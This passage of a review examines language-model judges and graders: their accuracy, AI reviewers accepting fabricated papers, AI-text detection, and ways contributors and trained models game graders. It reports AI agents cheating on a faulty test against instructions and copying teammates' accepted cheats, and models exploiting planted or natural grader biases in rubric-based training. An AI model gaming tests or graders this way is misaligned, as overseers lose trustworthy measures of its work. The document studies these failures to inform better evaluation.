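*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges on exam-style cases in German law, where a solution can be wrong, unlike essays that can earn marks for a debatable opinion. For each of 15 cases, the researchers selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use it, and one by AI alone. Three experts marked each solution blind. The main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, used the same rubric as the experts and also had a reference solution.

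The judge's marks for whether the result was correct had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' marks on human-written solutions and 0.62 on AI-written ones. The correlation fell by at least as much for identifying the legal issues, knowing the doctrine and treating the main problems in depth. Nagl and colleagues also measured how close each marker came to the mark given by the person who set the case. The judge, with some allowance in its favour, matched or beat three of the five expert reviewers on human-written solutions but none on AI-written ones. The five other judges they tried also did worse on AI-written solutions.

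There were only 15 AI-written solutions, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. The correlation would also be lower if the AI-written solutions were more alike in quality than the others, even if the judge's errors were no larger. The result is a reason to test judges separately on AI-written work, but it does not yet reliably measure how much worse they do on it.

A judge's scores can correlate less with experts' scores without being inflated on average. Across all 45 solutions, the judge's average differed from the experts' by just 0.01 points out of 100, because the solutions it scored too high were offset by others it scored too low.

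The rubric may have helped to prevent inflated scores. It gives 90 of its 100 points to legal reasoning, such as finding the right law and applying it to the facts, and only 10 to language and presentation. Some of the leading models wrote more than 2,000 words and still got half marks or less for applying the law and for depth. This is the best evidence here for Hao's advice to reward reasoning over style. But Nagl and colleagues found these long, shallow solutions by looking at the judge's scores, so they would have missed any that the judge scored too highly.

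### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

Unlike the German judge, a reviewer of new research has no reference solution, but reviewers use AI anyway. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept research that nobody had done. GPT-5 invented results, graphed them and wrote complete papers, using five methods to make the papers look convincing, either one at a time or all together. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their overall scores.

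To decide which scores counted as acceptance, they ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They set the strict threshold so that the panel would accept about 31.7% of those submissions, the conference's overall acceptance rate. They estimated that papers above the lenient threshold had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

| How the fabricated paper tried to convince | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, lenient threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
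|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even at the strict threshold, fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions, and fabricated papers with exaggerated improvements did twice as well. Jiang and colleagues didn't test fabricated papers without any of these techniques, so we can't tell how much each technique added.

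The reviewers often raised integrity concerns about a paper and still gave it a good score. o3 gave scores high enough for acceptance to 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged, depending on the technique. For o4-mini the range was 50% to 100%, but it flagged so few papers that each figure is based on only a handful. The reviewers produced comments and scores as separate outputs, and no rule required a serious concern to lower the score.

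The study had no human reviewers for comparison. Human reviewers might also have accepted many of these papers, because nobody can tell from consistent numbers alone that an experiment never took place. A high score is harder to excuse when the reviewer that gave it also suspects the paper of fabrication.

Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check for fabricated or unsupported content, and tested this on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that at least one reviewer flagged rose from 57.3% to 86.0%. But the instruction didn't make the panel stricter, as the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the strict threshold and from 37% to 58% at the lenient one. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, because these rates combine real and fabricated papers.

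The flags were also unreliable. The best result came from o3, which flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also 44.9% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 67%. When its only task was to look for fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. Across all three models and both methods, accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

With these error rates, flags would be less reliable in practice than in the test, where half the papers were fabricated. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3's better method would flag about 41 of them, along with 427 honest papers, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted. This would stop a panel from accepting papers it had flagged without further review, but people would have to look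 at nearly half of the honest papers.

### Opening the sources and checking the numbers

The reviewers in *BadScientist* could only read the paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers do better if they can also open the paper's sources and run calculations. They used AI to plant 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from slightly misquoting a value to reversing the conclusion of a cited study. Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers.

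| Reviewer | Citation errors found, astrophysics | Citation errors found, machine learning | All errors found, astrophysics | All errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 57.8% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

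Skepthical, the researchers' own system, always fetches the cited papers and compares them with the claims. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, could also have fetched them, but its records from the astrophysics test show that it never did. A grader that can choose whether to open a source may well skip it, so the system has to require this step.

In machine learning, fetching the sources brought no clear gain. Zubeldia and colleagues think that the models had already learned more of this literature. General knowledge could also reveal 14 of the 45 errors there, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Source checking is therefore most useful on obscure subjects, where invented support is also hardest to recognise from memory. Even so, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics.

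Running calculations also helped. Claude Code and plain Claude Opus 4.7 used the same model and instructions, but Claude Code could write and run programs. In astrophysics, it found 91.1% of numerical errors, compared with 79.1% for the plain version, and 71.4% of mathematical errors, compared with 55.0%. But the instructions mattered more than the tools. When Claude Code had only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no programs and found 28.8% of all the errors in astrophysics, less than half as many as with detailed instructions.

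OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost nothing even in machine learning, the field those reviews came from. It had presumably learned to write text that resembles a review but lacks the substance of one, just as a polished essay can lack an argument.

Skepthical raised 106 objections to the unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and a further check judged only 2.8% of them clearly wrong. Even unaltered papers can therefore draw several objections, most of them apparently justified or at least debatable, so a platform can't reject every submission that a source checker flags. Mathematical objections need particular care because, across the leading systems, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

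Language models did most of the judging in this study, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. Skepthical's overall lead is smaller than it appears in the table, because GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors when given a shorter version of the detailed instructions.

These tools check for contradictions within the paper or between the paper and its sources, so they can miss a careful fabricator who invents consistent data and cites real papers correctly. A reviewer would need to have the raw data and code, or repeat the experiment, to catch such fabrication. Neither study tested this.

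### Detecting AI text instead

Checking sources and data is slow. Detecting AI-written text and rejecting it is quicker, and detection can work well in exams. For each of their ten models, Zhong and colleagues trained detectors on that model's essays mixed with human essays from 2021. Detectors using either e-rater's features or perplexity classified 91% to 99.7% of essays correctly when the AI essays came from the same model as those used in training.

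These were unedited essays on two known questions. Hao (2026) writes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that no generally applicable method can reliably identify texts that mix human and AI writing. Watermarks, statistical patterns that an AI developer builds into a model's output, can disappear after modest paraphrasing. Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text is highly unreliable. A detector therefore tends to catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged and miss those who edit it a little.

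Even a perfect AI detector would be a poor test of quality. The GRE raters gave a 5 or 6 to 61% of GPT-4o's essays and 71% of Gemini's. In the German-law study, the main judge gave an average of 65.7 points out of 100 to people who could use AI and 50.0 to people who couldn't. The gap was about 14 points when humans blind-marked a smaller sample. A platform that only needs good legal analysis would therefore lose some of its best submissions by rejecting AI-assisted ones.

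Rejecting papers because they contain AI-written text could exclude many sound ones. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an analysis by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham in which a detector found at least one AI-written passage in about a quarter of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The figure was nearly half for economics papers on the preprint server arXiv. A single flagged passage may be only a reworded introduction, and it is not evidence about the quality of the data.

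Detectors also wrongly flag honest people's work. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) calculates that wrongly flagging 3% of human-written reviews could lead to 2,250 false accusations at a conference. Detection is even harder where reviewers may use AI to polish their own text but not to generate it, because a detector then has to distinguish polished reviews from generated ones.

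The rarer AI-written submissions are, the larger the share of a detector's flags that are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written submissions and 3% of human-written ones. If 200 of 1,000 submissions were AI-written, it would flag 180 of them and 24 human-written ones, so about 12% of the flags would be wrong. If only 20 were AI-written, it would flag 18 of them and 29 human-written ones, so most of the flags would be wrong.

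Jiang and colleagues warn that integrity flags may fall disproportionately on non-native English speakers and neurodivergent researchers, whose prose can differ from the text a detector was trained on. They want authors to have a presumption of innocence and a way to appeal, and they point out that reviewing the flags is extra work, often unpaid.

Where authorship matters, an exam board can record how candidates type, which is better evidence than the finished text. According to Hao, people composing an essay pause, type in bursts, go back and revise, while people copying out a finished text mostly don't. A board that sets only a few questions can also generate a couple of hundred AI essays on each and look for long overlaps with candidates' submissions. Hao reports promising results from this second method, but it doesn't work when people choose their own topics.

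## How contributors find out what a grader rewards

Contributors can rarely look inside a grader, but they can learn a lot about it from public information and from scores. Edgenuity described its keyword rule on its website, and exam boards publish rubrics so that candidates know what to practise. But a rubric only lists what the grader should reward. Candidates find out what it actually rewards by comparing scores, for example when a padded draft beats a tighter one.

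### The best of ten drafts

Submitting repeatedly can pay off even for someone who learns nothing about the grader. Suppose a contributor has ten equally good drafts, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points because the grader reacts to accidents of wording. Each draft has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 6 points (1.5 standard deviations) above the average. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so it's an even bet that the best one beats the average by more than 6 points. The expected score of the best draft is:

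expected best of n = μ + σ × eₙ

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and eₙ depends only on the number of drafts. For ten drafts, eₙ is 1.54, so the expected gain is 4 × 1.54, or about 6.2 points.

| Drafts scored | Expected gain from keeping the best | Chance that at least one beats the average by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 43% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 67% |
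| 20 | 7.5 | 89% |
| 100 | 10.0 | over 99.9% |

The first few attempts bring most of the gain. The last column matters when there is a pass mark. Someone whose work deserves 60 would reach a pass mark of 65 about one time in nine with one attempt, and about two times in three with ten.

Because the ten drafts are equally good, the whole gain is score inflation. If drafts differ in quality, picking the highest score brings some real improvement. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the grader's random error has a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5 (√(3² + 4²)), and the highest-scoring of ten drafts should score about 7.7 points above the average. Quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance in scores, so about 2.8 of those points reflect better writing and the other 4.9 come from the grader's random error.

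A grader with a fixed formula always gives the same text the same score, so a contributor has to reword the text to get a different one. A language-model judge may score identical text differently each time, in which case a contributor can get a higher score by resubmitting it unchanged.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Companies can use the same method to climb a ranking of AI models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

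Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much chance could affect the scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could explain the gap, but a company could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

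If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation from chance alone was about 11 points. For 27 attempts eₙ is about 2.0, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that really differ, but their results conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

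The researchers couldn't see the final scores of Meta's private variants, so they don't show how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. People do the voting, so the case is evidence about selective submission, not about automated graders.

Taking part in Chatbot Arena also gives companies data to train on. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues increased Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mixture. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that resembles Chatbot Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

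"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. If a company tested three identical models, the highest score would be only 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 2.0 if it tested 27. But a company could test one batch of three after another, so the limit would achieve little unless the site also published every score.

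### Sharing what works

One person's scores are usually too noisy to reveal a small bias. Suppose that adding a table raises a score by 1 point, and that scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 4. A contributor would need about 128 drafts with a table and 128 without for a 1-point difference in the averages to be twice its standard error. A group of 256 people could find the same bias if each posted one score. If a trick adds 4 points, eight drafts of each kind would be enough, so one determined person could find it.

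Small tests also make some useless tricks look effective. If ten people each test a different useless trick on eight drafts and compare the results with eight ordinary drafts, the best-looking trick will seem to add about 3 points. Some of the advice on forums is therefore probably worthless, but it takes little effort to follow, and people can drop it later. Coaching companies can better tell which tricks work because they see many candidates' results. The templates for the Pearson Test of English spread partly through such companies.

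Contests can speed up the search for what a grader rewards. The data-science site Kaggle ran one called "LLMs - You Can't Please Them All". *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) describes a contest of this kind, in which participants submitted short essays to several language-model judges and earned more points the more the judges disagreed. The paper also analyses the winning entry, which made the winner's discovery available to everyone, including people who build judges.

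A contest scored this way rewards texts that fool some judges but not others. A text that won undeserved top marks from every judge would score nothing, because the judges would not disagree. The results therefore provide little information about weaknesses the judges share.

AI agents can also learn tricks from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code that labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

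When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those who saw only honest work. When shown exactly one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

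Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, and also that the record shows them a method they hadn't thought of, which even a rejected cheat can do.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with smaller teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

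Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The habit did not carry over in the large networks, where no submission was labeled "accepted" and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These agents faced a broken code test that no honest solution could pass, unlike someone writing an essay for a grader. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But platforms and exam boards do publish accepted work as a guide, and if some of it gamed the grader, contributors who would never have looked for a trick could learn one from it.

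### Kaito's Yaps

Kaito, a company that analyses discussion of cryptocurrency, ran a programme that made such tricks potentially valuable. People who connected their accounts on the social network X earned points, called Yaps, for posting about crypto. Many expected the points to bring them a share of a new digital token.

Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* says Kaito's AI analysed each post to decide whether it deserved points. Blockworks' *Crypto sentiment analytics platform Kaito AI prepares for token launch* reported in February 2025 that Kaito gave weight to relevance, originality and engagement from reputable accounts. A user's standing also depended partly on how many influential accounts followed them. The February article quotes one X user's estimate that a point was worth between $20 and $140.

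People began trying to game the system early on. A trader advised others to get replies from their influential followers and to post at the best times of day. A few accounts claimed to have earned hundreds of Yaps for posts that repeated a single word, though Blockworks didn't confirm this. An equally uncertain estimate valued 100 Yaps at $2,000 or more. If both were right, a few seconds of typing would have earned points worth at least that much.

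*Kaito Adjusts Crypto Mindshare Algorithm After Backlash* (Okoth, 2025) reports that weeks of complaints had led Kaito to change its algorithm by June 2025. One researcher complained that many of the top-ranked users knew little about the projects they promoted. Another critic described an account that posted more than 900 replies in a day. Kaito said it would exclude posts that were only about rewards or rankings, limit how many posts counted each week, and give more credit to people who contributed consistently.

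The changes apparently weren't enough, and on 15 January 2026 X banned apps that pay people to post and cut off their access to its systems. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed them for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reports that Kaito's token was down 14.5% when the article appeared. Kaito then announced it would close Yaps and its paid leaderboards and replace them with a more conventional marketing service.

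Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, wrote that over the previous year the company had tried stricter eligibility rules, higher thresholds, different incentives, and filters based on users' social and blockchain activity. He said that low-quality posts and spam had still largely remained across the crypto world. He also pointed to changes in X's algorithm and to rival programmes with looser rules or none. Spreading the blame served his interests, but he had little reason to exaggerate how badly his own filters worked.

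Most of this coverage comes from outlets with ties to the crypto industry. The Block discloses that its majority investor also invests in other crypto companies, and Blockworks sells research and conferences to the industry. Their reports of what Kaito and X announced are more reliable than the users' claims they repeat.

Engagement also counted towards the score, so a poor post could have done well because influential people replied to it, even if the AI had judged its content correctly. To find out whether the AI misjudged content, somebody would have to compare its scores for content alone with experts' judgments of the same posts.

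### Revising a text until the grader likes it

A contributor working alone can have a chatbot grade and rewrite their work. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model graded each essay and suggested changes, another copy rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Three people also graded each version without seeing the earlier ones.

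When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, it scored the rewrites much higher than people did, although it had roughly agreed with them about the originals. The human scores fell in the last round, while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or later declined. GPT-4 also scored its rewritten essays too high, but the human scores rose towards the end.

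Another copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier drafts or comments gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge and the human graders also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the rewriter saw different numbers of earlier drafts. A platform that lets a judge give a contributor feedback on drafts should therefore use a copy that hasn't seen the conversation to grade the final version.

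### Training a model against a grader

Training a model on a grader's scores automates the search for what the grader rewards, on a much larger scale. The model described earlier, whose output collapsed into a two-word heading, was an extreme result of such training.

The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To measure true quality cheaply, the researchers used one fixed reward model in place of human readers, then optimised a language model against an imperfect imitation of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that, as the model moves away from its starting point, its true score first rises roughly with the square root of the distance, so that going four times as far brings only about twice the gain, and then falls. The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much the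 probabilities of the model's outputs have changed.

Since then, developers have increasingly trained models with a language-model judge that applies a written rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in such a judge so that they could watch a model find them:

training score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

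Here b is 1 if the answer contains the favoured feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success.

A small model, Qwen3 4B, was trained with each bias on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs it learned to exploit the bias, and its training score kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. In the other two it didn't, perhaps because the favoured feature rarely came up in that kind of task.

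When the exploitation began depended on how often the feature appeared in good answers at the start. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers are more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the feature. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 116 in the three runs with a ratio above 0.9, but only after about 460 steps in the two with a ratio below 0.6. Training that rewards good answers also makes the features that come with them more common, which creates more chances for the model to be rewarded for the feature alone.

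In separate tests, training without a planted bias raised the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bias toward certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bias toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. All three exploited biases left the model worse at following instructions than before training. The researchers planted the biases, so these results show how exploitation develops but not how often ordinary judges have biases this strong.

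Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used graders with naturally occurring faults. They trained a model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They checked the results with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training.

When GPT-4o mini was the grader, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. At each check, the researchers looked at the rubric points the model being trained had newly earned. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these points early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

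An ordinary accuracy test would have done little to predict this. Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly awarded points in 10.3% of its medical decisions. That figure covers all decisions and the other covers only newly earned points, but the comparison shows how training can concentrate a model's gains on the grader's errors. Many of the errors were simple. In about a third of the cases, a criterion required two things and the grader gave credit when only one was present.

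The stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem. After a model received medical training with this grader, the panel of three judges preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without the rubric. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

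Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were part of the cause. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It's much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

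The study doesn't prove that the rubrics caused the decline, and no people compared the two models' answers. But the judges' usual preference for length is unlikely to explain their verdict, because they preferred the shorter answers.

### Hiding, rounding or delaying scores

A platform can make these searches harder by giving contributors less feedback. If it hides scores completely, they can't pick the draft that happened to score highest or test a trick directly. They can still ask another language model to imitate the judge, and tricks that work on the imitation may also work on the real judge. In the AlpacaEval experiment described earlier, a reply tuned on reworded prompts did almost as well on the official prompt.

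Rounding the displayed scores only partly reduces the gain from choosing among drafts. Suppose a contributor's ten drafts average 70 before rounding, with the same standard deviation of 4, and the platform shows scores to the nearest ten. Most drafts show as 70, but there's a two-in-three chance that at least one shows as 80. Choosing one of the 80s, or any 70 if there are none, raises the expected unrounded score by about 4.6 points, compared with 6.2 when the platform shows exact scores. If the platform also pays by the rounded score, a contributor with 74 gets the 70 rate and one with 75 gets the 80 rate, even though a one-point difference is far smaller than the grader's own noise.

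Delaying scores mainly slows contributors who need one score before they write the next draft. With a week's wait, ten rounds of revision take ten weeks. But someone who submits ten drafts at once gets all the scores after a week and can still pick the best, much as a company can with private variants on Chatbot Arena.

A better option may be to show a provisional score and base the final decision on a fresh one. If the luck in the first score doesn't carry over to the second, the highest-scoring of ten equally good drafts has no advantage on average. A bias that affects both scores, such as a preference for length, would carry over in full.

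Kaggle similarly hides the test data in its machine-learning contests and calculates final scores after the deadline. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report that public rankings have generally held up well on hidden data, which suggests that contestants hadn't gained much by fitting their entries to the visible scores. However, the researchers are promoting their own platform, and a contest with a known right answer is easier to score than an essay. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce results that depend on secret tests.

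All of these measures harm honest contributors. Without a score they can't tell which draft is better, and without an explanation they may not notice that the grader has rejected a correct answer over a spelling mistake. Newcomers lose the most, because experienced contributors and coaching companies can still use what they learned when scores were visible. A platform could reduce the harm by commenting on specific faults, such as an unsupported claim or a wrong calculation, without revealing how many points it deducted for each.

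## Panels of graders and randomised rubrics

Hiding scores makes it harder to discover what a grader rewards but doesn't change what it rewards. A platform can also combine several graders into a panel, or vary the rubric between submissions, in the hope that a trick that works on one grader or rubric will fail on another.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that each of n graders makes errors with variance s², and that the errors of any two graders have correlation r. If r is positive, we can split each error into a part that all the graders share, with variance r × s², and a part that belongs to one grader alone, with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging the scores leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the other part by n:

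variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

For five graders and a correlation of 0.6, this is s² × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5), or 0.68 s². With five independent graders, it would be 0.2 s². Since 1 ÷ 0.68 is about 1.5, the five correlated graders are only as precise as one and a half independent ones. This figure is the panel's effective size, which is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) for n graders with correlation r. At a correlation of 0.6, it stays below 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, however many graders the platform adds.

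The formula describes errors that vary around zero, but a gamed text shifts scores in one direction. Wang and colleagues model a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and averaging reduces only the noise. If all five graders add a point for headings, the average rises by a point, as it would with five hundred such graders. If only two of the five do, it rises by 0.4 points.

Soumik's tests of five judges, described earlier, show both cases. The judges' net preferences for padded answers average +0.18, less than half the worst judge's figure, but their preferences for markdown average at least +0.41. A contributor facing that panel would have less reason to pad answers but would still gain from using headings.

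### Ways of combining the scores

The choice of rule matters most when a trick works on some graders and not others. Suppose five graders score a gamed text that deserves 4 out of 10. The last rule in the table uses the mean unless the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 2 points, in which case it sends the text to a person, who always gives the deserved mark.

| Rule | Trick fools one grader (9, 5, 4, 4, 3) | Trick fools four (8, 8, 7, 7, 4) | Trick fools all five (8, 8, 7, 7, 7) | Honest text that deserves 7 (8, 7, 7, 6, 4) |
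|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Median | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Minimum | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Disagreements go to a person | 4 | 4 | 7.4 | 7 |

Taking the median score protects against a trick that fools a minority of the graders, but a trick that fools a majority still earns full credit. In practice the median may differ little from the mean. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three leading models to score AI-written diagnoses and found no clear advantage in the median, because the three agreed so closely. The models were still consistently stricter than human experts, and the researchers had to calibrate their scores on 300 expert scores.

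Taking the minimum score requires only one grader to resist gaming, but it also lowers honest contributors' scores. With five graders and a correlation of 0.6, the lowest score averages about 0.74 s below the mean even when nobody is gaming. A platform can lower its pass mark to compensate, but a text that one grader wrongly scores low will still fail. For yes/no verdicts, the equivalent rule accepts a submission only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for AI-written database queries.

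Sending a submission to a person when the graders disagree gives the best results in the table, except when the trick works on every grader. The graders then agree, so no person reviews the submission. The rule is therefore less useful the more often graders make the same mistake.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels of language-model judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three small models from different companies, taking a vote on right-or-wrong questions and averaging scores from 1 to 5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did, with kappas of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 compared with GPT-4's 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

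Part of the panel's lead came from a poor prompt for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's members were also about equally good, which is when averaging helps most.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

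In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had been answered by 100 people, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a platform would need reliable labels to identify that model.

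If people had read every question on which Kohli's nine models disagreed, they would have read 681 of the 1,000 in the main dataset. The models were unanimous on the other 319 but wrong on 29 of them, and those errors would still have gone through. Many questions in the dataset were chosen because people disagree about them, so clearer material should need fewer human readings.

Rewording the prompt left the correlation between errors almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

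Newer judges are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten setups built from five small open models had a correlation of about 0.2 and was equivalent to at least 3.5 independent judges, but its majority was right only 60% of the time.

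Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same kind of questions as Kohli and estimated that a 32-model panel had an effective size of about two votes. Replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker, less similar ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

Graders with different designs may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which output probabilities for the permitted verdicts and write no text. On the items where one of them, Jev, was most confidently wrong, three language-model judges made the same error in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

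Some of these shared errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But shared errors still limit how much a second automated judge can help. The judges' median verdict was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. Passing the decision models' uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

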